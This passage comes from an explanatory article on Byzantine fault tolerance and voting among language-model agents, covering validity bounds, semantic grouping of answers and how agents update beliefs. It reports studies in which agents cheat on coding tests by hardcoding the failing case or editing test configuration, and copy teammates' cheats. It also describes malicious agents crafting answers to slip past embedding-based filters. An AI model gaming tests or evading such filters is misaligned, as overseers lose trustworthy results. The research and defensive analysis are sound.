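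Joint failures also need inspection by hand. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Qwen3-235B solved all but seven of the 500 MATH-500 problems at least once in 12 attempts. One fairly ordinary model could therefore solve at least ten of the 17 problems that all 67 of Chen's models failed, which suggests that strict grading or unlucky single attempts produced some of the joint failures. Manrique and colleagues examined their hardest questions and found several that were unfair. Some referred to a document that the models had not received, one depended on a recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that gave the same figure as both thirty and ten percent.

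A vote can go wrong well before every member fails. He and Yu's calibration procedure counts how many honest agents approve each invalid proposal. An operator who treats mistakes as faults also needs to count how many agents are wrong in any way, to see how often that number exceeds the chosen f.

The one-third bound allows at most four faults among 15 agents. In the Colombian law results, at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong on 27 of the 305 questions, or 8.9%. A calculation from the models' average accuracy that assumed independent errors would put this at fewer than one question in 50,000. An operator would need to count how often the models in their own group are wrong together on the kind of decision the group will make.

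## What changes when answers are not simply true or false

A program that counts shared errors first has to decide which answers are the same. This is easy when models choose a lettered option. But when two agents write a diagnosis, a plan or an explanation, they can agree in different words, and a protocol that counts matching votes may count their answers as different.

### Why replicas can compare bytes

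The client in Castro and Liskov's protocol can find f + 1 matching results by comparing bytes because honest replicas are deterministic. Language-model agents can agree on an answer and still word it differently. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of two replies about the capital of France, one of which opens by praising the question. Both say Paris, but a program that compares bytes would count them as different answers. If ten honest agents each write a paragraph, probably no two paragraphs will be identical, so a client that needs two matching replies won't get them.

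An operator can restore exact matching by having one agent write an answer and the others vote on whether to accept it, so that every vote refers to the same text. He and Yu's quorum rules cover this case, but the group can only accept or reject that answer, even if another agent has a better one. When every agent writes its own answer, He and Yu require a further rule for deciding which answers count as the same.

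### Choosing among many options

Even when agents choose from a fixed list, the classical guarantees are weaker if the list has more than two options. Suppose four agents, one of them Byzantine, choose among eight options numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and agree on each digit separately. The honest agents choose 001, 010 and 100. In each position, two of these three numbers have a 0, so the group may decide on 000, which no honest agent chose. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) notes that strong unanimity permits this outcome because the honest agents started with different values.

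A stricter rule, honest-input validity, requires the decision to be some honest agent's starting value. Neiger (1993), in *Distributed Consensus Revisited*, showed that the number of honest agents this takes depends on the number of possible values, m. When messages arrive within a known time, the condition is

n > max(3, m) × f

Decentralized Thoughts' *What about validity* (2022) gives a short proof that a protocol can decide on an option no honest agent holds. Suppose there are ten agents and five options, with two agents holding each option. When no agent is faulty, the protocol decides on, say, option 1. Now suppose the two agents holding option 1 are Byzantine but behave exactly like honest agents. The other eight receive the same messages as before, so they decide on option 1 again, although no honest agent holds it. Signatures do not help, because the Byzantine agents send only what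 honest agents would have sent.

With one Byzantine agent instead of two, the group can safely choose the most common option. If no honest agent shares the Byzantine agent's option, that option has only one vote. The nine honest agents are then spread over at most four other options, so at least one of those has three or more votes.

When messages can take arbitrarily long, the agents cannot wait for everyone, and the missing votes may be honest. *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2002) extended the analysis to this case. With more than two options, agreement requires n > (m + 1)f and a protocol that makes random choices. The table shows how many Byzantine members a group of ten can tolerate.

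| Number of options | Known limit on delays | No limit on delays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 0 | 0 |

When agents answer in free text, the number of possible answers is unlimited, so the honest agents may all give different ones. If even one member may be Byzantine, a group of any size therefore cannot guarantee that its decision is an honest agent's answer.

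A weaker rule lets the group decline to answer, so it needs no more agents than ordinary agreement does. If all honest agents start with the same value, the group must choose it. Otherwise the group may choose any honest agent's value or report no decision. A protocol can enforce this by considering only values that at least f + 1 agents sent. But a group that compares free text word for word would report no decision almost every time.

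### How large a lead a vote needs

Honest-input validity allows the group to choose an answer that only one honest agent favours. An operator who runs a vote usually wants the answer that most honest agents favour, which is harder to guarantee. Suppose six honest agents favour A, two favour B, and two Byzantine agents vote for B. If two of A's supporters are slow, the others see a 4–4 tie. Fitzi and Garay proved that when messages can be delayed without limit, no protocol can guarantee the honest favourite if its lead among honest agents is only 2f, which is four votes here. A lead of 2f + 1 can be enough.

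The requirement is milder if all the votes arrive and every honest agent holds the same set. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, prove that a winner that leads the runner-up by more than f votes is then the honest favourite. In one of their tests without such a rule, eight honest agents judged whether evidence supported a climate claim. Five said the evidence was insufficient and three said it supported the claim. Two Byzantine agents voted with the three, which produced a 5–5 tie. The protocol's published rule for ties favoured "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's view.

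Requiring a lead of one vote stopped this attack. Requiring the lead of three needed for a guarantee left more tasks undecided. On 50 tasks, it cut the share that the group decided from 90% to 72% when the Byzantine agents voted without seeing the other votes, and from 92% to 64% when they saw those votes first.

### Agreement on numbers

Agents can compromise on numbers in a way they cannot on a list of options. In approximate agreement, which Dolev and colleagues introduced in 1986, honest agents' final values only need to be within a small distance of one another and within the range of their starting values. Trimming, as in the thermometer example, is one way to achieve this. *Can AI Agents Agree?* gives language-model agents the stricter task of settling on exactly the same number.

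Some answers are lists of numbers, or vectors. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, imagine three honest agents and one Byzantine agent that must agree on the probabilities of three outcomes. Each honest agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to a different outcome and 1/6 to each of the other two. If the group agrees on each probability separately, it may settle on 1/6 for all three. Each number is within the range of the honest agents' values, but the probabilities add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

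Vaidya and Garg therefore require the decision to be a weighted average of the honest agents' whole lists, with no negative weights. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. If each list has d numbers and delays have a known limit, exact agreement requires

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

Without a limit on delays, even approximate agreement requires n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1.

A triangle shows why the requirement grows with d. Suppose three agents each hold a pair of numbers, these pairs are the corners of a triangle, and any one agent may be Byzantine. The decision must lie on the line between the two honest agents. Nobody knows which two are honest, so the decision would have to lie on all three sides at once, which is impossible. Adding a fourth agent solves the problem for pairs. If each agent holds three numbers instead, four agents at the corners of a triangular pyramid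 fail in the same way, and each further number requires another agent.

With a known limit on delays, ten agents can tolerate three Byzantine members when agreeing on two numbers, two when agreeing on three numbers, one when agreeing on four to eight, and none when agreeing on nine or more.

A value within the range of the honest agents' answers is a good estimate only if those agents' errors point in different directions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They averaged the estimates of up to 30 copies of the same model. The share of answers within a factor of ten of the reference value rose only from 31.6% for one copy to 33.4% for 30. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that the copies shared on each question, which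 averaging cannot remove. A team of five different models did better than any of its members. Some of the reference values were implausible, so part of the apparent shared error came from the test itself.

### Why averaging does not work for text

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common length is 768 numbers. By Vaidya and Garg's formula, a group would then need 770 agents to tolerate one Byzantine member, and the result would still be a list of numbers, not a sentence. Jo and Park avoid this problem in DecentLLMs by combining only the evaluators' scores and returning one of the existing answers.

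An answer that falls between two honest answers also isn't necessarily true. If some honest agents place a software bug at line 40 and others at line 80, that gives no reason to look at line 60. Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* about elections where numbers stand for candidates, since candidate 2 is not a compromise between candidates 1 and 3.

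Xu and Ounis found that the embeddings of honest answers can lie far apart while those of malicious answers lie close to the centre, which makes it hard to reject outliers as trimming does with numbers. Their filter measured the angle between embeddings and accepted answers within 37 degrees of a central one. One honest answer in ten was more than 57 degrees from the centre of the honest group. The attackers gave the same verdict as most honest agents but supported it with misleading reasoning, and 90% of the attacks written to evade the filter passed it.

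In a larger test with 200 attacks, a filter based on embeddings caught at most 8% of them when set to reject 5% of honest answers. A simpler filter, which checked how closely an answer's wording matched that of the others, caught 38% to 80%. Giving the agents a stricter answer format worked even better. It made the honest answers about 20 times less spread out without bringing the attacks any closer to them, so the attacks stood out. That result comes from only eight tasks, but an operator can easily test it.

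Embeddings do not fully solve the determinism problem either. Xu and Ounis ran the same embedding model on the same texts in two computing environments, and the results differed by up to a few parts in ten million. This is negligible for most purposes, but it matters in their protocol because agents sign a hash, a short code calculated from the data, which changes completely if the data differ at all. Rounding the numbers makes a mismatch less likely but does not rule it out.

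### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual alternative is to put answers with the same meaning into one group and count each group's votes. A typical system works as follows:

1. Each agent writes an answer.
2. A program compares the answers and decides which ones mean the same.
3. It puts those answers into one group.
4. The group with the most answers wins.
5. The system returns one answer from the winning group.

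The difficult step is deciding which answers mean the same thing. For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* uses fixed rules, such as checking whether two final answers are mathematically equal. For other questions, a language model can test whether each answer implies the other. *The Six Sigma Agent* instead compares embeddings, which it says puts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" in the same group. It concludes that its calculation of how quickly voting reduces errors still holds.

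That conclusion assumes not only that the agents err independently but also that the grouping makes no mistakes. Two sentences that differ only by one digit or the word "not" can have similar embeddings and be grouped together by mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this kind of mistake among the failures it found in records of agents working together, including cases where the agents treated different dates or values as equivalent.

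Suppose ten agents investigate why a payment service stopped working. The cause was an expired security certificate, and four agents say so in three ways. Two write "the certificate had expired", one writes "the certificate was out of date" and one writes "nobody renewed the certificate in time". Three other agents all write "the disk was full", which is wrong. Of the last three, one blames a lack of memory, one blames a firewall rule and one blames a database error.

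| How the program groups the answers | Votes for the certificate | Votes for the full disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By exact wording | 2, 1 and 1 | 3 | Wrong answer wins |
| Correctly by meaning | 4 | 3 | Right answer wins |
| Misses one phrasing about the certificate | 3 and 1 | 3 | Tie |
| Treats "out of memory" as "disk full" | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Makes both mistakes | 3 and 1 | 4 | Wrong answer wins |

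No agent changes its answer in any of these cases. The result depends entirely on the program that groups the answers, and adding voters does not make that program more reliable.

Grouping appears to be fairly accurate on easy material. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, with most mistakes involving long-winded refusals. If each answer independently had a 94% chance of being grouped correctly, the program would group all ten correctly only 54% of the time. Many mistakes would not change which answer wins, but a single mistake can change the result when the vote is close.

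The grouping program can also make agreement harder. If each agent runs its own grouping model, honest agents may hold the same ten answers and still choose different winners. One trusted program for the whole group prevents this, but its mistakes affect everyone. He and Yu assume a deterministic rule that assigns equivalent answers to the same class, and say that each application has to justify the assumption. They count an honest answer that the program fails to match with the others towards u, the budget for unusable support.

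A Byzantine agent can write its answer to manipulate the grouping program instead of the other agents. In the example, it might write "the disk was full, so the certificate could not renew and expired". A program that links each answer to any similar one could then join the two main groups. Xu and Ounis found chains of this kind among honest answers. Their definition required every member of a group to be close to one central answer, but their software accepted a group if its members were linked through a series of similar answers. In 5 of 73 cases, the group met only the looser test. Under that test, the two ends of a five-member chain could be 149 degrees apart and have little in common.

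### Partly right, vague and hedged answers

The correct grouping was clear in the payment service example, but some answers can be grouped correctly in several ways. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, calls the task "inherently underdetermined" because the right grouping depends on phrasing and level of detail. The study prompts its grouping model to combine answers that recommend the same drug or class of drug.

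How the program groups answers can decide a vote. Suppose ten agents recommend a drug for high blood pressure. Four choose amlodipine, three choose metoprolol and three choose propranolol. Amlodipine wins if the program groups answers by drug. But metoprolol and propranolol are both beta blockers, so if the program groups answers by class, beta blockers win by six votes to four. The agents would still have to choose between two drugs with three votes each. Neither grouping is a mistake, so the operator has to decide which one fits the purpose before seeing the answers.

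An agent's answer may be partly right, such as when it gives the correct cause of a failure but the wrong date. A program that groups answers only by cause will count this answer with the correct ones, and the system may then return it. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a language model picks the best answer from the winning group, so the majority supports the general claim but a single model chooses the details.

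The vague answer "a certificate problem" follows from two different causes, "the certificate had expired" and "someone revoked the certificate". If the program groups answers only when each implies the other, the vague answer stays separate, and one of the specific answers loses a vote that was probably meant to support it. If the program accepts an implication in one direction, the vague answer could join either group.

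**Hedged answers.** *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a grouping model instructed to ignore expressions of uncertainty, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" counts the same as a flat statement. This is sensible for finding out what an agent thinks the answer is, but it would be dangerous in a vote on deleting a database, where "probably safe, but I could not check the backup" should not count as "safe". An operator can ask for the verdict and the confidence separately, so that both are kept when the answers are grouped.

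Models have no basis for classifying some statements as true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models with statements about invented places, such as a city called Staakess, and found that the models' internal states carry a separate signal for such statements. A probe that can answer only "true" or "false" has to give them one of those labels, and may do so with high confidence. This is a further problem for Zheng and colleagues' method of weighting answers, because they trained their probes on only two labels, right and wrong.

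A ballot can include "cannot tell" as a third option. With ten agents, honest-input validity can still be guaranteed with up to three Byzantine members if message delays have a known limit. Without a known limit, adding the third option reduces that maximum from three to two.

Whether a claim is true can depend on context. "This copy of the database is unused" may be true at noon and false an hour later. To handle this, He and Yu require every vote to specify the exact request, the state of the system and the evidence behind the vote. The protocol does not combine votes that refer to different evidence. The operator still has to decide in advance which parts of the context matter.

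### Splitting an answer into claims

Many of these difficulties become smaller if the agents vote on separate claims. The answer "the certificate expired on Tuesday, which stopped the service, and renewing it will fix the problem" contains four:

- The certificate has expired.
- It expired on Tuesday.
- Its expiry stopped the service.
- Renewing it will fix the problem.

A program can check the first two claims by reading the certificate, and an engineer can test the fourth on a copy of the system. Only the third needs the agents' judgement. Because each claim is a yes-or-no question, the ordinary one-third bound applies. An agent that has the date wrong can still vote correctly on the cause.

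However, the accepted claims may not form an answer that anyone gave. Suppose one agent accepts both that the certificate expired and that an expired certificate would stop the service. A second accepts only the first claim, and a third accepts only the second. Each claim passes two to one. Together they imply that the certificate stopped the service, but only one agent believes that. The group that agreed on a binary number one digit at a time had the same problem. The agents can take a final vote on the combined answer, but they need a rule for what to do if that vote fails.

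Splitting an answer also requires identifying its claims, and a model that does this can omit or distort one, especially in a long answer. Even if a group judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, it gets all of ten independent claims right only about 60% of the time.

### Same answer, different reasons

Agents may also give the same answer for incompatible reasons. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) treats this as a warning sign. When eight samples from a medical model agree, it tests whether their reasons imply one another. In a second test, it searches for documents that contradict the answer, shows them to the model and counts how many of the eight samples keep their answer. The first test uses no outside evidence, so it could miss a shared misconception, which could produce matching explanations as easily as matching answers.

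Requiring agents to agree on reasons also does not let a group safely decide more cases. Xu and Ounis prove that whenever their test of shared reasoning is strict enough to guarantee the honest majority's verdict, that verdict already leads by more than f votes, so a simple vote count would give the same guarantee. In their experiments, the two methods decided exactly the same tasks. Recording the shared reasoning may still help someone audit the decision later.

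### When wrong answers scatter

Open answers mostly make agreement harder, but they can also let the correct answer win without a majority. Suppose 30% of a large group answers a question correctly. If the question is yes or no, the other 70% all give the same wrong answer and win. If the question is open and the most popular wrong answer gets only 20%, the correct answer wins.

The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any one wrong answer, even without a majority. This is how four agents out of ten could identify the expired certificate. It also helps explain why agreement among different models worked well on competition mathematics in *LLMs as a Jury*.

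Scattering helps less when the agents are copies of one model, because more votes mostly reinforce that model's usual answer. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests on GSM8K, where answers are numbers and mistakes could easily scatter, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time on average across 13 models. At least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the questions, but voting captured almost none of that gain. Presumably, on most of the questions that a single copy tended to miss, a wrong number came up more often than the right one. These models mostly had to answer before explaining their reasoning, so models that reason first may do better.

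Scattering protects only against honest mistakes, because Byzantine agents can agree on a wrong answer beforehand. They also need fewer votes to win when the question is open, since the other agents' votes can be split among many answers. In the payment example, if two of the three agents with scattered answers were Byzantine, they could say "the disk was full" and win by five votes to four.

### Measuring which effect wins

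An operator can find out which effect is stronger by testing the agents on questions of the relevant kind with known answers. People who have not seen the correct answers then group the agents' answers by meaning. The important measurement is how far the correct group leads the largest wrong one, because overall accuracy does not show whether the wrong answers are spread across many groups or concentrated in a few.

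Suppose eight honest agents answer 200 such questions, and the operator wants to tolerate two additional Byzantine agents. The right answer leads by at least three votes on 110 questions, leads by one or two votes on 40, and ties or trails on 50. Without Byzantine agents, the vote gives the right answer on at least 150 questions, or 75%. Two Byzantine agents that know the most popular wrong answer can tie or overturn the 40 close votes, so the right answer is sure to win on only 110 questions, or 55%.

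The operator can then repeat the count with the automatic grouping program. If the honest agents win 130 questions instead of 150, the program has lowered their win rate by ten percentage points. Asking for shorter answers in a fixed format might recover more of that loss than adding agents would.

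## Whether honest agents follow the protocol and stay honest

The proofs behind the one-third bound assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly and stay honest. A false message may give a machine a wrong value, but it does not change the program it runs. Language-model agents receive both their instructions and their peers' messages as text, so a peer's message can change how they behave. They may also misapply rules that nobody has tampered with.

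### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer tested whether honest agents can complete a very simple agreement task. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, it proposes a number, explains the choice in a few sentences, reads the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The task ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No agent has any reason to prefer one number to another.

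When no agents are faulty, an ordinary program would solve this in one round by having every agent send its number and adopt the lowest. The language-model agents succeeded in fewer than half of 600 runs without faulty agents.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
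| Qwen3-14B, told that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with no mention of Byzantine agents | 75.4% |

Just mentioning possible traitors lowered the larger model's success rate by 16 percentage points, and groups that did agree took about twice as long. The agents apparently became more hesitant. Honest members of a classical protocol take the same precautions whether or not anyone is faulty, so knowing that traitors may exist doesn't make them perform worse.

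The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly failed by running out of time, which is a loss of liveness, and rarely settled on an invalid number.

Theory does not guarantee that these groups can meet all of the game's requirements. By Neiger's condition, when one member may be Byzantine, a group choosing among 51 numbers needs at least 52 members to guarantee that it settles on an honest agent's starting value. In theory, the honest agents can still agree on some number in the groups with one, two or three Byzantine members, which are all within the one-third bound. The stalls are failures to reach even this agreement.

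The Byzantine agents followed a single strategy and could not equivocate, so a stronger attack might have done more damage. On the other hand, both models were small and came from one family, and the larger one did far better. Results with other models are mixed. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), openly available models reached consensus in only 7.6% of games with 36 agents (165 of 2,160). Most of the successful games finished within 30 rounds, while the others tended to get stuck. The agents in that study had competing incentives, which makes agreement harder.

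More rounds do not reliably help either. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 15 honest agents facing two Byzantine ones agreed in four of ten trials when they had 10 rounds, seven when they had 20 and two when they had 30. With six Byzantine agents, they never agreed, regardless of the number of rounds. These groups were unfiltered, meaning that the agents' only instructions for responding to the proposals they read were in the prompt.

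### How agents change their minds

A prompt can ask an agent to move towards its peers, but how far it moves depends on the model. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured this for eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test concerned one claim, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory. The prompt contained a conversation in which the model had already estimated the probability that the claim was true, followed by a peer's estimate. Dhayalkar then calculated the model's new estimate by averaging all possible two-digit answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This avoids the noise of sampling a single answer.

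The tests combined seven starting estimates, seven peer estimates, four ways of wording the peer's message and 45 claims, which makes 8,820 exchanges per model. Another 315 per model had no peer message, bringing the total across eight models to 73,080.

If x is the agent's old estimate, y is the peer's and x′ is the agent's new one, the weight that the agent gave the peer is

λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x)

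Suppose an agent at 35% hears a peer say 80%. If it moves to 50%, λ is 15/45, or about 0.33. If it moves to 90%, λ is about 1.22, and the agent has moved past its peer's opinion. If it drops to 26%, λ is −0.2, and the agent has moved away from its peer's opinion.

Averaging protocols, including trimming, need every λ to lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise an update can fall outside the range of values the agent holds and hears, and it no longer follows that the gap between honest agents never grows. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside that range, partly because models also revise their estimates when no peer has spoken. The share drops to 4% to 38% when counting only updates that left the range in the direction opposite to this tendency. When the two opinions were at least 30 percentage points apart, agents moved away from the peer in 5% to 24% of cases.

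Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates grew in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model. It never grew when a program replayed the same encounters with ordinary averaging.

Leaving the range can improve an agent's answer. An agent that receives estimates of 40% and 60% for a true claim and answers 90% breaks the averaging rule but gets closer to the truth. The range matters for thermometers because their readings are the only evidence available, whereas a model may have information that its peers have not mentioned. Whether leaving the range helps depends on which way the model tends to drift.

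Groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. Dhayalkar turned the measured updates into a formula and used it to simulate groups of 10,000 agents over 30 rounds. Groups based on the two smallest Qwen models became confident in false claims, and reached the same final average belief whether they started at 30% or 70%. Groups based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B ended up believing the false claims in 83% and 88% of runs, respectively. Real groups of 12 agents based on these two models finished with average beliefs of 73% and 79% in false claims, while groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents finished at 14%.

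This evidence is narrow because the real groups discussed only four claims, two of them false. Over all 15 false claims in the paired tests, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B drifted slightly towards disbelief on average, so groups might have rejected other false claims. Model size is a poor guide to whether a group will reject false claims. Qwen2.5-3B groups rejected them while Qwen2.5-7B groups accepted them, but the 3B groups also drifted towards disbelief on the true claim.

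### Does the shape of the network matter?

Dhayalkar's title comes from a comparison of 27 simulated networks, in which algebraic connectivity explained none of the variation in the groups' final average belief. Algebraic connectivity is zero when a network is in separate pieces and grows as the network becomes harder to split. The wording of messages mattered more than connectivity in these simulations. In the real groups, changing the network moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

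This is compatible with the filtering protocols' need for a sufficiently r-robust network. The robustness conditions concern whether honest agents can converge at all while some neighbours lie to them, whereas Dhayalkar mostly studied groups without liars and measured where they ended up. In classical averaging too, if every exchange preserves the group's average, the network affects how quickly the group converges but not the value it converges on. However, the starting average often had little influence on where the groups ended up, which does conflict with classical averaging.

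Network shape did matter when researchers measured agreement itself. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* used one incomplete network, which a computer check showed met the condition for filtering with up to four Byzantine agents but not with five. The agents agreed often with up to four Byzantine agents and less often with more. The filter added little there, though, so the experiment does not show that the theorem explains this pattern. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* also concludes that designers need to consider network structure when agents can share information only locally.

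The robustness conditions also assume a fixed update formula, so an operator who relies on one of these conditions needs a program, rather than a language model, to compute each agent's next value.

Some of Dhayalkar's simulations included stubborn agents, a mild kind of faulty member that always reports 95%. When they made up a tenth of the group, they moved the final average by at most 15 points, but the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero for Llama. That looks like the stalling in the number game, though the measure may exaggerate it. Dhayalkar counted a consensus only if the standard deviation of beliefs was below 0.12. If a tenth of the agents stay at 0.95 and the rest agree on 0.5, the standard deviation of the whole group is 0.135. The other agents may therefore have agreed with one another in more runs than Dhayalkar counted.

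### How cheating spreads

Drifting agents are still trying to follow their instructions. A more serious problem is an agent that breaks its instructions because it has seen another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played.

Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or report the problem. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In the team experiments, agents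 could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs.

The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
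| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

An agent that copies the cheat is Byzantine by the classical definition, because it no longer follows its instructions. It became Byzantine by reading a teammate's work, without anyone taking control of it or changing its model.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and a working cheat also shows the agent a method it might not have found. Both probably contribute, since agents copied the same code more often when the record marked it as accepted, but many copied it even after a rejection. Acceptance could also start the cheating. When agents working alone read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else do so.

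The habit lasted within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On the second problem, which accounted for a third of the agents in these networks, nobody cheated.

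Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different ranking of companies. They trained small models until the models learned to fool the testing software, then showed the resulting programs to other models as examples. After seeing ten examples that used a test configuration file to report failures as passes, Claude Opus 4.7 produced such cheats 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 less than 1%. When the examples instead ended the test run early, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 was 19%. An operator therefore cannot assume that a rate measured for one model and one kind of cheat applies to another.

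### When cheating grows and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues also studied chains in which each agent learns from programs that passed at the previous step. A simplified version of their model shows when a rare cheat becomes common. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs, and a small share x of all passing programs are cheats. About kx of the agents then see one cheat. If θ is the chance that such an agent copies it, about kxθ of the agents cheat. If u is the chance that an agent writes a genuine passing program, the share of cheats among the next set of passing programs is about kxθ/u. Each step therefore multiplies the share by

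R = kθ / u

If agents see five programs and copy a single cheat 10% of the time, R is 0.63 on tasks they can solve 80% of the time, and the cheat dies out. On harder tasks that they solve 30% of the time, R is 1.67 and the cheat spreads, because the agents produce too few genuine solutions to dilute it.

The experiments fit this pattern. Over the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the original source had left, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro one kind of cheating increased along the chain. Agents also added more persuasive justifications for the trick as they passed the programs on.

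When faults spread between agents, it is very hard to choose f, the number of faulty agents the group should tolerate. Suppose a group of seven tolerates two Byzantine agents, and one agent cheats in view of the other six. If each of the six independently has a 34% chance of copying it, the group ends up with more than two cheaters about 66% of the time. If the chance is 94%, this almost always happens. An operator who tested the agents one at a time and found that 7% cheated would not have expected either result.

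### The classical adversary that moves

Some models in distributed computing allow machines to become faulty during a run. In *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025), the attacker watches the protocol run and chooses which machines to corrupt along the way. Agreement is still possible if the attacker corrupts fewer than a third of the machines in total.

A mobile adversary can eventually corrupt every machine, but only f at a time. Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, worked out how large a group must be for trimming to succeed against one. They built on an earlier result for mixed faults:

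n > 3a + 2s + b

Here a is the number of members that equivocate, s is the number that send the same wrong message to everyone, and b is the number whose fault is obvious to all, such as members that stay silent. When the attacker leaves a machine, it recovers its program from memory that the attacker cannot alter, but its current values may still be corrupt. Up to f machines can be recovering while the attacker occupies f others, so the required size depends on what the recovering machines do.

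| Behaviour of a recovering machine | Condition | Smallest group for f = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that it was corrupted and stays silent for a round | n > 3f + f = 4f | 5 |
| Does not know, and sends everyone the same corrupt value | n > 3f + 2f = 5f | 6 |
| Does not know, and sends messages that the attacker prepared | n > 3f + 3f = 6f | 7 |

In a fourth version, the attacker can move between machines only when they send messages, as a virus might, and recovering machines know that they were corrupted. The ordinary condition n > 3f is then enough.

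That last version seems close to a cheat that spreads through shared code, except that the classical attacker leaves one machine when it moves to the next, so the number of faulty machines stays at f. A cheat can spread to six teammates while the first agent goes on cheating. None of these bounds covers a case where the number of faulty agents can grow without limit.

Recovery is also harder for an agent than for a machine. An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and the text it reads, so restoring the model alone changes nothing. Vaid's test with fresh agents suggests that clearing the conversation removes most of the effect. But *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on, describes agents that save such ideas in files, so the ideas return after the conversation is cleared. An operator who wants the equivalent of a tamper-proof program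 therefore has to check the agents' notes and shared files as well. In the same study, the ideas did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about them.

### Group structures with one faulty agent

Even when faults do not spread, one faulty agent does more damage in some groups than in others. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put a faulty agent into each of six systems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes directly into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

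Performance fell by 23.7% in linear groups, where each agent passes its work to the next. It fell by 10.5% in flat groups, where all agents talk to one another as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical groups, such as two debaters and a judge. The paper's conclusion reports larger drops for hierarchical groups, 9.2% and 12.1% for the two kinds of error, so its ranking is more trustworthy than its exact figures.

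Redundancy probably explains the ranking better than hierarchy does. The judge in a debate sees two attempts at the same task, only one of them from the faulty agent, whereas in a chain the faulty coder writes the only program. The comparison also included just two systems per structure, which differed in their prompts, roles and number of agents.

A hierarchy is safe only if the agents at the top work correctly. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues always corrupted an agent that did the work, never the judge. When they instead corrupted an agent that assigned work, programming scores fell further in both systems they tried. In one system, the score was 26.8 with a corrupted coder and 22.0 with a corrupted product manager.

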